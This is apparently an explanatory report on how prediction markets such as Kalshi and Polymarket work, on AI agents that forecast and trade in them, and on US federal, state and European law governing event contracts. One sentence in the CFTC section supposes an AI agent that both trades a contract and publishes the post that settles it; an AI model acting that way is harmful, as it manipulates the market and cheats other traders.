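# Regulating prediction markets when AI agents trade and forecast

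## How prediction markets work and what an AI agent does in one

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether an event happens. These event contracts usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so their price lies between $0 and $1. Traders, journalists and researchers commonly read the price as the probability of the event. People bet on the choice of a new pope in 1503, and betting on public affairs was not new then. Modern electronic prediction markets date from 1988, when the University of Iowa opened a small market on that year's US presidential election. The general public began trading in large numbers only in the 2020s. Much of the trading now involves automated traders, which are programs that place orders without a person approving each one. Some of these are AI agents, in which a language model or other learning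 system determines what to research, how probable an event is, or what to trade.

### One contract from listing to payout

A prediction market contract might pay $1 if the official US unemployment rate for December is above 5 percent. The exchange writes the rules, names the source that will decide the outcome (here the Bureau of Labor Statistics) and lists the contract, which trades until a closing date. If Yes costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event is more than 30 percent likely buys it. For the trade to happen, someone else must buy No for 70 cents. The exchange holds the combined dollar and pays it to whichever trader turns out to be right.

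Kalshi, one of the two leading exchanges, adds a fee that depends on the contract's price, P. The traders' website NexusFi gives the formula as 7 percent × P × (1 − P) for a "taker", who accepts an offer already on display, and a quarter of that for a "maker", who posted the offer. Makers pay only in some groups of markets, according to Oddpool, another traders' website. The taker's fee is 1.47 cents on a 30-cent contract and peaks at 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Our buyer, paying 30 cents as a taker, therefore needs the true chance to be above about 31.5 percent, rather than 30, to expect a profit.

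The buyer, who paid 30 cents for Yes, can sell before the result is known. If bad economic news lifts the price to 45 cents, the buyer can sell on Kalshi by buying No at 55 cents. A Yes and a No together are always worth a dollar, so the exchange cancels the pair and releases the cash. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial of AI agents trading with real money, describes this mechanism, called netting. The buyer gains 100 − 30 − 55 = 15 cents, or a little under 12 cents after two taker fees.

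Traders who hold a contract until it settles are paid according to its resolution, the decision about which side won under the contract's rules and named source. Kalshi's own markets team makes that decision, and a trader's request to settle is only a suggestion, as DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains. Resolution takes from one hour to more than twelve, mostly depending on when the source's data arrive, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Polymarket, the other leading exchange, uses an outside system called UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set window. After a challenge, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who vote against the majority forfeit part of their stake, so voters have as much reason to guess the majority's view as to find the truth.

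Both methods have produced results that surprised traders. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would appear in a suit before July. Many news outlets described the Ukrainian president's outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, but UMA resolved the contract to No, on the ground that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. The Kalshi case, in February 2026, involved a contract that was to pay a dollar if Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, no longer held that office by the start of March. US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on the last day of February, and Kalshi, applying a clause about deaths, paid Yes holders the last price before the death instead of a dollar. Because an event contract pays according to its wording, its price is at best the probability that the wording will come true.

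### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of derivatives, as a designated contract market, the status that allows an exchange to offer event contracts to the public. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and settles the trades on a blockchain; it also has a separate US platform. Most volume figures for both count what contracts could pay out, not what traders paid. For example, a purchase of 100 Yes contracts at 30 cents counts as $100 of volume, though the buyer spent $30. *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026), a machine-written summary of figures from the venture firm a16z crypto, gives $123.6 billion in potential payouts across prediction markets for October 2026, against $22.7 billion in cash paid, or about 18 cents per dollar of possible payout.

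Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that sports contracts and "combos" made up about 85 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1 percent. These shares, too, are based on potential payouts rather than cash staked. This matters a great deal for combos, also called parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. Four independent events at 30 percent each have a joint chance of 0.8 percent, so a dollar of payout costs about a cent. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that on one record Saturday in September, long-shot parlays made up 38 percent of Kalshi's $3.01 billion volume on stakes of $4.1 million. Sport's share of the cash staked is therefore probably lower than 85 percent, though nothing suggests that it is small.

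Elections made prediction markets famous, but they are now a small part of the trading between presidential races. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

### Two ways of making a price

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose traders are offering 200 Yes contracts at 30 cents, 300 at 31 and 500 at 33. Someone who wants 600 at once buys all of the first two lots and 100 of the third for $186, an average of 31 cents each. The lowest remaining offer is then 33 cents. How far a given sum moves the price therefore depends on how many offers are waiting, and a quiet market may have hardly any. Exchanges deal with this by recruiting market makers, which are traders or formulas that continually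 offer to buy and sell. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, in force from March 2024, required participants to keep quotes in designated contracts during specified hours. For combos, a trader instead asks for a price, and other participants may answer with quotes.

The alternative to an order book needs no second trader at all. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is a formula that always quotes a price for every outcome. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome i, and let b be a constant that the operator picks. The formula keeps a running total:

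C = b ln(Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is the slope of C:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

These prices always add up to 1. With two outcomes, b = 100 and nothing yet sold, each contract is priced at 50 cents. Buying 50 Yes contracts raises C from 69.3 to 97.4, so the trader pays about $28, and the price of Yes rises to 62 cents. If b were 1,000, the same purchase would raise the price only to 51 cents. A larger b keeps prices steadier but increases the most the operator can lose. Starting from equal prices, that maximum is b ln n for n outcomes, or $69 when b is 100 and $693 when b is 1,000. Polymarket used an automatic formula based on Hanson's rule until late 2022, when it switched to an order book.

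### Reading a price as a probability

The usual argument is that traders seeking profit push the price toward their own estimates. A trader who believes that our 30-cent contract has a 40 percent chance of paying $1 expects to make 10 cents on it before fees. That trader buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the contract is overpriced sell, which pushes the price down. Trading stops when nobody with money left expects a profit larger than the fee. This process, called information aggregation, combines what separate people know into one price.

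The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz studied traders with logarithmic utility, who judge a gain relative to the wealth they already have. At price π, a trader with wealth w who thinks the probability of Yes is p wants w(p − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means betting on No. Setting the total across all traders to zero gives a price equal to their average belief, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $3,000 and believes 20 percent, and another has $1,000 and believes 60 percent, the price is 30 cents. If the second trader also had $3,000, the price would be 40 cents, even though neither trader's belief had changed.

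Their result depends on the assumption about utility. The economist Charles Manski considered traders who care only about expected profit and each stake the same fixed sum. In that model, a price of 30 cents implies only that 30 percent of traders hold beliefs above 30 percent. The average belief could be as high as 51 percent, if those traders are certain of the event and the rest are just below 30, or as low as 9 percent, if those traders are barely above 30 and the rest think the event impossible. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that under reasonable attitudes to risk the price stays close to the average belief, and real prices do carry a lot of information. Manski's range is still a good reason not to treat a price of 30 cents as a measurement of the average belief.

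Prices can also differ from true probabilities for more practical reasons. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices became more accurate as the closing date approached, but that buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average. A 5-cent contract has usually had well below a 5 percent chance of paying out. If a trader can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in twelve months is worth only about 96 cents today. Some buyers want insurance, so a firm that would suffer if unemployment rose may pay 33 cents for a contract with a 30 percent chance of paying out. Traders also have no reason to correct a price when the error is smaller than the fee and the spread (the distance between the best offers to buy and to sell, often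 2 to 5 cents according to Zhang and colleagues).

Researchers check forecasts against results by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 30 percent of events priced at 30 cents will occur. Researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent. If the event happens, their scores are (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, their scores are 0.09 and 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

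A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who gave 60 percent to five events, including the three that happened, and zero to the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12, because those forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Neither score shows whether the forecaster would make money, since a trader profits only by being more accurate than the market price, and by enough to cover the cost of trading.

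### What software does in these markets

A bot that trades in a prediction market can be doing any of four different jobs. The simplest is execution. For example, a person decides, based entirely on their own opinion, to buy 5,000 contracts at up to 32 cents each, and a program splits the order and waits for sellers.

Arbitrage does not require forecasting the event. If Yes costs 46 cents on one exchange and No costs 51 cents on another, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect a dollar, provided both exchanges resolve the question the same way. The margins are thin. At Kalshi's taker rate on both purchases, fees would total about 3.5 cents, turning the 3-cent gain into a loss.

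A market-making program might offer to buy Yes at 29 cents and sell it at 31, earning the difference each time it does both. It can lose money to better-informed traders. If the unemployment figure leaks and the program is slow to change its quotes, it sells for 31 cents a contract now worth a dollar. Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some of the institutions now trading on these platforms make markets, while others quote prices on parlays or bet against small traders' habits, such as overpaying for long shots.

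The AI agent takes on the remaining job, which is to form a forecast and trade on it. The roles can overlap, since a language model could also make markets. But only software that forecasts can bring a new judgment about the event into the price, and forecasting is the only role in which it becomes hard to say whose judgment the trade expresses.

*Prediction Arena* describes how such an agent works through one trading cycle. Zhang and colleagues gave each of six leading language models of early 2026 $10,000 in a Kalshi account and let it trade from January to March, with a decision every 15 to 45 minutes and without human override of individual trades. At the start of each cycle, the agent received current prices and spreads, the contracts' rules, its cash and positions, and its recent wins and losses. On Kalshi it chose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets; on Polymarket it could search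 the whole exchange. It then researched the event using web searches and its notes from earlier cycles, and estimated a probability. It was also instructed to check which side wins under which conditions. Next it calculated the expected profit after fees, decided how much to stake, and placed the order. The surrounding program blocked any trade that exceeded the agent's cash or put more than 15 percent of the account into one market.

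An agent that puts the chance at 40 percent expects to make 40 − 30 − 1.47, or about 8.5 cents, on each of our 30-cent contracts. *Prediction Arena* let each model choose its stake. A common textbook answer is the Kelly rule, which follows from logarithmic utility and stakes (p − π) / (1 − π) of the account, ignoring fees. In our example, the rule stakes one seventh of the account, about $1,430, which is just inside the 15 percent limit and buys roughly 4,760 contracts if enough sellers are waiting. The expected profit is about $406, but if the true chance is 25 percent, the same trade has an expected loss of $308. A machine can do this arithmetic easily, but whether the trade is a good one depends on the accuracy of the 40 percent estimate. All six models in *Prediction Arena* lost money on Kalshi.

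Agents of this kind raise the questions of which law applies and whether the price can still be trusted. A company can use the unemployment contract to protect itself against a recession, as it would a financial derivative, while someone else can buy the same contract as a bet. The CFTC and several states disagree over who governs such trading, and neither derivatives law nor gambling law was developed for AI agents that make their own forecasts. Averaging traders' forecasts into a price works best when traders know different things and make different mistakes. Many agents built on a few language models and reading the same web pages could all make the same mistake, and the more money they traded, the more it would distort the price. This would also affect people who never trade. Chernikova reports that the asset manager Franklin Templeton takes no positions on the outcomes of specific events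 but uses its own AI analyst to feed prediction-market data into its investment views.

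## Federal derivatives law and the courts

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the US statute that governs futures, swaps and the exchanges that list them, a trade's legal status depends on the contract and where it trades, not on whether a person or a program placed the order. The owner of an AI agent is therefore in the same unsettled legal position as anyone else who trades on Kalshi. The CFTC regards a contract on a football game as a federal derivative, while many states regard it as a bet, which they may license, tax or ban. In 2026, two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions on the question.

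### What makes an event contract a swap

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a contract to deliver wheat at a given price. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress brought swaps, another kind of derivative, fully under the Commodity Exchange Act and defined them broadly. The definition includes any contract whose payment depends on "the occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence of an event", if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

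The unemployment contract clearly fits this definition, but football contracts fit less clearly. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the rule the CFTC proposed in June, repeats an argument from one of the agency's court briefs that sporting events generate billions of dollars of economic activity and affect regional and national markets. How far the definition reaches depends largely on the word "potential". A home win that fills the local bars has a commercial consequence, but so does almost any event that people bet on. Whether Congress meant the definition to cover so many events is one of the main questions in the court cases.

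The definition matters because of two other provisions. One allows members of the general public to trade swaps only on a designated contract market. The other gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps and futures that trade on such an exchange, so the same jurisdiction applies if an exchange lists event contracts as futures. The CFTC argues that this jurisdiction preempts state gambling laws, meaning that federal law displaces them and states cannot apply them to these trades.

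The CFTC supports its conclusion with history and the text of the Act. Congress created the agency in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules, and one senator explained at the time that Congress had struck limiting words from the bill so that preemption would be complete. Under the Act, practically anything can be a commodity except onions and movie box-office receipts. The agency argues that Congress could have written an exception for sport too, but didn't. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that Congress chose broad words, not that anyone in 1974 or 2010 expected them to cover sports betting.

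### The special rule on gaming, war and crime

A registered exchange can list a contract without permission if it certifies that the contract complies with the law and files the certificate at least one business day before trading opens. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's request for public comment in the Federal Register of March 16, 2026.

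In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to block some event contracts under a provision usually called the special rule. It applies to contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law. If the CFTC determines that such a contract is contrary to the public interest, no exchange may list it. The agency can also add similar activities to the list by regulation. Under the statute alone, a contract on a war is lawful until the CFTC decides otherwise. The agency's 2011 regulation was stricter and barred exchanges from listing any contract that involved, related to or referenced one of the five activities. This later caused a problem for defenders of sports contracts, because Kalshi relied on the CFTC's authority while seeming to break one of its rules.

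In 2023 the CFTC refused to let Kalshi list contracts on which party would control Congress, partly because it reasoned that the contracts "involve" gaming, since buying one amounts to betting on a contest. A federal judge in Washington overturned the refusal in 2024. The judge read "involve" to mean that the event itself must be a game or a crime, and that it is not enough for trading on the event to resemble gambling. An election is neither, so Kalshi could list its contracts. Football is a game, so under the same reading the CFTC can still block sports contracts.

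### Exchange duties and automated traders

The Act places most of its everyday obligations on the exchange. The exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must watch trading closely enough to prevent manipulation and price distortion. It must also enforce the terms of its contracts and, where necessary, limit or monitor the size of speculators' positions. Its criteria for giving traders access must be impartial and transparent.

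Impartial access matters to anyone who runs an AI agent, because a designated contract market could exclude agents only under a general rule that it could defend as non-discriminatory. Such a market matches traders with one another, whereas a sportsbook sets its own odds, takes the other side of each bet and often restricts customers who win too much. AI agents could also weaken position limits, since a limit of $25,000 per trader achieves little if one owner can run twenty agents through twenty accounts and the exchange can't tell that they belong together.

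In 2015, the CFTC proposed regulating automated traders directly. Regulation AT would have required some firms that trade by algorithm to register with the agency and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected strongly to the source-code provision, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2020. It then adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, put electronic orders through risk checks before they trade, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. These principles apply whether the trader is an AI agent or a simple script. In December 2024, CFTC staff published an advisory on AI that created no new duties but reminded regulated firms that their existing ones apply whatever technology they use.

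The March 2026 request for comment contained 40 questions on blockchains, insurance, inside information and many other subjects, but none on AI or algorithmic traders. This omission is surprising because programs do so much of the trading in these markets. The word "automated" appears once, in a passage about the exchanges' own computer systems.

One of the CFTC's 40 questions, whether exchanges should be able to offer trading on margin, could still affect agents' owners a great deal. A trader on margin puts up only part of the possible loss. Traders currently pay for event contracts in full, so a faulty agent can empty its account but can't lose more than that. With margin, it could leave its owner in debt.

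### The CFTC's new rules in 2026

The CFTC's policy on event contracts reversed within two years. In May 2024, the previous Commission proposed to treat every contract in the special rule's five categories as contrary to the public interest. Michael Selig, who became chairman in December 2025, withdrew that proposal in February 2026. In March, the staff issued an advisory on the duty to avoid easily manipulated contracts, as the law firm Katten recounts in *Game Plan or Game Changer?* The Commission also published its 40 questions that month, and the proposed rule followed on June 10.

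The agency repeatedly raised concerns about manipulation. In September it warned exchanges about "mention markets", which pay according to whether a person uses certain words, meets someone or attends an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before they list such contracts. The risk arises because the person can decide the result. An AI agent that could both trade a contract and publish the post that settles it would pose the same risk.

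In October, the CFTC issued two measures on the definition of "swap". One, effective immediately on publication, excludes licensed sportsbooks' bets from the definition, and the other would include event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the second measure covers contracts on sports, politics and culture and is meant to put them outside the states' authority.

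The November measure is the most likely to help regulators find AI agents. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), it moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. Identity data won't show whether a person or an AI agent is trading through an account, but regulators need it to connect multiple agents to the same owner.

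On December 4 the CFTC approved its final rule on the public interest, release 9334-26. The test has two steps:

1. The CFTC asks whether the contract involves one of the five activities. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that a contract now does so only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity. A contract on whether one country will invade another therefore involves war. A contract on whether oil will pass $100 a barrel does not, even if a war is the likeliest reason for it to do so.

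2. If the contract does involve a listed activity, the CFTC decides whether it is contrary to the public interest. The agency weighs benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

The June version had a preliminary step of checking that the contract was an event contract. It also listed the exchange's ability to police a contract as a factor, and it treated games of random chance as likely to fail the test. That treatment of random games makes sense if the benefit of these markets is information, because nobody has information about the next spin of a fair roulette wheel for a price to aggregate.

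The deadlines favor the exchanges. CoinLab reports that a review must begin within 10 days of listing and may last up to 90 days, so a decision comes at most about 100 days after trading opens. The statute allows an extension only if the exchange agrees. Under the June proposal, a review would also count as concluded if the Commission issued no adverse order in time, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A contract on next Sunday's game will have paid out long before the review deadline. For sports, the review therefore matters mainly because it determines which types of contract an exchange can keep listing.

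Much of the money is in sports contracts. Gayed cites the final rule's figure of about $6 billion for sports contracts in December 2025 alone, across 1.55 million customer accounts. The CFTC puts trading in all event contracts on registered exchanges at a little over $25 billion in 2025.

The CFTC has not tried to ban sports contracts. Its June proposal would generally have allowed contracts on final scores, point differentials, win-loss records and progress through a tournament, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. It would probably have blocked contracts on injuries and "micro-bets", which are bets on small events within a game, as DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* explains. The final rule still distinguishes broad results from individual actions during play, where the risk of manipulation is higher.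 A pitcher can deliberately throw one bad pitch with almost no harm to the team, whereas deliberately losing a whole game usually takes more effort and more people. Contracts on single actions also give fast programs their greatest advantage over people watching on television. If exchanges drop these contracts, automated traders will lose some of their best opportunities, although the CFTC's stated concern is the players.

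The day before, the agency had proposed rules on how exchanges sell to the public. According to Gayed, the 226-page proposal would restrict undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and the use of credit cards. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) reports that the proposal also covers clearing trades directly for retail customers and that the public has 60 days to comment.

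The final rule, which Selig calls a "durable, transparent framework", is certainly more transparent than what came before, but its durability is doubtful. It takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, so no earlier than February 2027, and a later Commission could replace it just as this one dropped the 2024 proposal. In July, 44 states, both Republican and Democratic, opposed the proposed rule in a comment filed by the Ohio Attorney General (2026), which argued that the CFTC had no statutory authority for it and that it was arbitrary in any case. The CFTC also cannot settle by regulation whether federal law preempts state law. That depends on what Congress enacted, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The CFTC has somewhat more room to interpret the word "swap", because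 Congress directed it to define the term further, jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### The appeals courts disagree

In 2025, New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in the state. Kalshi sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the injunction in April 2026. The judges had to decide only whether Kalshi had a good enough chance of winning, so the ruling is not a final judgment on the merits.

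The majority accepted that sports contracts on a registered exchange are swaps, and that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction therefore covers them. The court wrote, in a passage the CFTC quotes, that Congress had acted "to do away with the patchwork of state regulations". If every state could ban contracts on a national exchange, the patchwork would return. The special rule supports this view, because Congress foresaw gaming contracts and left the decision about them to the CFTC.

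One judge dissented, viewing Kalshi's sports contracts as in substance the same product that a sportsbook sells, despite their legal form. States have long regulated gambling, and courts normally presume that Congress does not take away such a power unless it makes that intention clear.

Much of this disagreement depends on how one describes the area of law that Congress took over. If that area is trading on federally registered exchanges, it includes Kalshi's contracts, and New Jersey's law has to give way. If Congress took over derivatives but left sports gambling alone, New Jersey can enforce its law. The text of the Act doesn't settle which description is right. The phrase "exclusive jurisdiction" supports the first, but a different section expressly overrides state gaming laws for certain transactions away from these exchanges. The states can fairly ask why Congress didn't use the same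 words for trades on an exchange if it wanted the same result.

In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and seven other western states, ruled for Nevada. The federal district judge in the Nevada cases had already set out a narrower reading of the statute in late 2025, based partly on the word "occurrence". Under that reading, who wins a game is the outcome of the event, not its occurrence, so a contract that pays if the game is canceled might be a swap, but a contract on the winner is not. The distinction is thin, because "the home team wins" describes an event in ordinary English. Congress also included the phrase "the extent of the occurrence", which suggests that it cared about more than whether something takes place.

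The Nevada judge made a better argument, based on consequences. If a bet on a game is a swap, then every licensed sportsbook has been selling swaps to the public away from a designated contract market, which the Act forbids. Congress would have outlawed the whole state-licensed industry in 2010 without anyone noticing. The CFTC's October exemption for sportsbooks removes the immediate absurdity, but it also means that the same wager on the same game is a swap on Kalshi and not at a sportsbook. The statutory definition depends on what a contract pays on, not on who sells it, so opponents can treat the need for an exemption as evidence that the CFTC has misread the definition.

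District judges elsewhere have also disagreed. A judge in Maryland refused Kalshi an injunction in August 2025, while one in Tennessee granted one in February 2026. In September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. A direct conflict between appeals courts is the most common reason the Court takes a case.

### What the outcome means for an agent's owner

If the Third Circuit's view prevails nationally, someone in Pennsylvania who runs a Kalshi trading agent like those in *Prediction Arena* can use one account under one set of federal rules, and the agent can trade sports contracts. The same would be true in Utah, which allows no gambling.

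If the states win, Kalshi would have to comply with each state's gambling law or withdraw its sports contracts there. An owner who still wanted to bet on sport would have to use a licensed sportsbook. This would be worse for an agent than for a person, because sportsbooks commonly prohibit automated betting in their terms and have no duty of impartial access. States with a predominance test, under which a game is gambling if chance outweighs skill, would also have to decide how the test applies to software forecasts. The unemployment contract would probably survive, because it has an obvious economic consequence even under the narrow reading of "swap".

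While the courts remain divided, an agent's owner has to keep track of location, because state betting laws usually depend on where the customer is when placing the bet. This is simple for a person betting by phone, but an agent may run on a server in Oregon for an owner who lives in Philadelphia and is on a flight over Nevada when the agent places the order. The lawsuits concern exchanges, not individual traders, so they offer little guidance on which location counts. A cautious owner would give the agent a list of permitted markets for each state and plan for an exchange leaving a state while the agent still holds contracts there.

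### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has less of a jurisdictional problem, because its Gambling Act 2005 covers most event contracts. The Act's definition of betting includes bets on the outcome of any event and on the likelihood of anything occurring. Betting exchanges such as Betfair, where customers bet against one another much as traders do on Kalshi, have operated under gambling law for two decades. In 2019 the financial regulator banned the sale to retail customers of binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. A company that wanted to open an exchange like Kalshi in Britain would therefore normally apply to the Gambling Commission.

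France and Germany are stricter. Both countries' financial regulators also banned binary options for retail customers in 2019. French law allows online betting only on approved sports and horse races, and Polymarket blocked French users in November 2024 after the gambling regulator began to examine it. German states license betting on sport but not on elections or other public events, so there is no obvious legal way to sell an election contract to ordinary customers in Germany.

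These choices affect automated traders too. The European Union's financial market rules require an investment firm that trades by algorithm to notify its regulator, test its systems and keep controls on them. Those rules apply to financial instruments, so they don't cover an agent's trades in an event contract that a country treats purely as a bet.

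## Skill versus chance when software makes the forecast

In the traditional legal definition, gambling combines a stake, an element of chance and a prize. Event contracts have a stake and a prize, since the buyer of a 30-cent contract risks 30 cents to win a dollar. The element of chance is harder to establish, because many states treat a contest as gambling only if luck matters enough to the result, and an AI agent that forecasts well enough to profit regularly appears to be using skill, unlike a roulette player. The definition matters only if federal law lets states apply their gambling laws to event contracts, and the courts have yet to settle whether it does.

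### How much luck makes a contest gambling

Nearly every contest involves some luck. As the Illinois Supreme Court observed in *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020), chess players draw for the white pieces, and an opponent may be ill. The court described three tests that states use to decide how much luck makes a contest gambling. Under the predominance test, the most common, a contest is not gambling if skill is more likely than chance to determine the result. Under the material element test, a contest is gambling if the result depends on chance to a material degree, even when skill matters more. The any chance test, which Texas uses, treats a contest as gambling if it involves any luck, so an event contract would count as gambling however good the trader's software was.

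Some statutes can also make skill irrelevant by covering bets on events the bettor does not control. In New York, a person gambles by staking something of value on a contest of chance or on "a future contingent event not under his control or influence", in the words of the Penal Law that the Second Circuit quoted in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013). The part about future events does not mention skill. Even if an agent predicted the unemployment rate exactly, it would have no control over unemployment, so its owner would be gambling under the plain words of the statute. New York may be able to apply this definition to prediction markets. On July 8, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, as Rose (2026) reports in *Why Congress and the Courts Should But Won't Outlaw Futures Prediction Markets*. The criminal penalties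 apply to people who promote gambling "other than as a player", so the exchange faces a greater risk of prosecution than the agent's owner.

Nevada's definition of a wager is about as broad, covering money risked on any occurrence whose outcome is uncertain. Arizona's definition also covers future contingent events but excludes genuine business contracts, including those to buy or sell securities or commodities at a future date. Kalshi cited that exception in its suit against the state, according to Schall's *Prediction Markets*.

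A definition like New York's, read literally, also covers fire insurance and grain futures. A contributor to IMGL Magazine (2025), a gambling-law periodical, accepts this and replies that the law regulates such contracts separately because they are socially valuable. The writer puts event contracts in the same group, but the states dispute that they belong there.

The federal concept of "gaming" does not depend on the balance of skill and luck either. Chambers' *From Guidance to Rulemaking* explains that the definition the CFTC proposed in June covers recreational activities with rules that depend on measurable skill, luck or athletic performance. The law firm Cahill notes that it includes poker but excludes elections. Proving that a game takes skill would therefore not exempt a contract on it from federal review.

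### Poker and the long run

The most detailed judicial attempt to measure skill is *United States v. Dicristina* (2012), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York. Lawrence DiCristina ran Texas Hold'em games in the back room of a Staten Island warehouse, and the house took 5 percent of each pot. A jury convicted him under the federal Illegal Gambling Business Act, but Judge Jack Weinstein set the verdict aside. Weinstein read the Act as covering only games in which chance predominates, which he took to mean that it accounts for more than half of the outcome, and found that poker was not one of them.

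The evidence came mainly from Randal Heeb, the defense's expert, who analyzed 415 million hands from the website PokerStars. Heeb split the players into two groups at random. He used the first group to build an index of skill, by relating 240 statistics about how people played to how much they won. When he applied the index to the second group, players with high scores won more, or lost less, than players with low scores. If poker were pure chance, how people played could not predict their winnings.

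The index had to be tested on fresh players because players picked for their past results may only have been lucky. David DeRosa, the government's expert, simulated 1,000 people each tossing a fair coin 100,000 times, then picked out the ten biggest winners and losers. Their records looked much like those of the best and worst poker players, even though the coin tosses involved only chance. An AI agent's past profits may also reflect luck, especially if its owner tried twenty agents and shows only the best.

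Heeb also estimated that a player from the more skillful half would be ahead of one from the less skillful half 90 percent of the time after about 900 hands, or some 30 hours of play, and 95 percent of the time after about 1,400 hands. By another of his calculations, skill determined more than half of the outcome after as few as 240 hands.

DeRosa thought the balance of skill and chance should be judged over a single hand, because a player may leave the table after any hand. He also asked how a game could be one of skill when so many players lost money. Part of the reason was the house's cut. In one group of games, 28 percent of players made a profit over the year, and 37 percent would have without the cut. Weinstein rejected both arguments. He reasoned that golf and chess are games of skill even though golfers hit lucky shots and most people who enter chess tournaments lose their entry fees.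 DiCristina's customers often played for four or five hours and came back, and Heeb had shown that better players did better even with the same starting cards.

This ruling was very favorable to gamblers, but it would not have helped someone trading football contracts, because Weinstein distinguished poker from sports betting. A poker player can bluff an opponent into folding a better hand, while a knowledgeable bettor can pick the winning team, he wrote, "but cannot make them win".

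A year later, in 2013, the Second Circuit reversed the ruling and restored the conviction. It held that the Act requires only a gambling business that breaks state law, involves at least five people, and either runs for more than 30 days or takes $2,000 in a day. Since poker for money was already gambling under New York law, the balance of skill and chance was "inapposite". The court did not fault Heeb's measurement of skill. Weinstein's willingness to judge the game over the long run was unusual because, according to JURIST's *Poker* (2012), most courts applying the predominance test had called poker a game of chance.

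### Fantasy sports

In daily fantasy sports, each entrant picks a roster of real athletes and scores points from their performances that day. This resembles trading event contracts more than poker does, because entrants forecast events they cannot affect.

Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 in 2016 to enter a one-day fantasy basketball contest on FanDuel. Wu won by 221.1 points to 96.3 and collected $200. Dew-Becker sued under an Illinois law that lets the loser of an illegal bet of $50 or more recover the money from the winner. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the predominance test and ruled that the contest was one of skill, so Wu kept his winnings. The court relied on statistical studies, above all *Luck and the Law*, a 2018 paper by Daniel Getty and colleagues on quantifying chance in fantasy sports and other contests. The paper found that "skill is always the dominant factor"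 in one-on-one contests on professional basketball.

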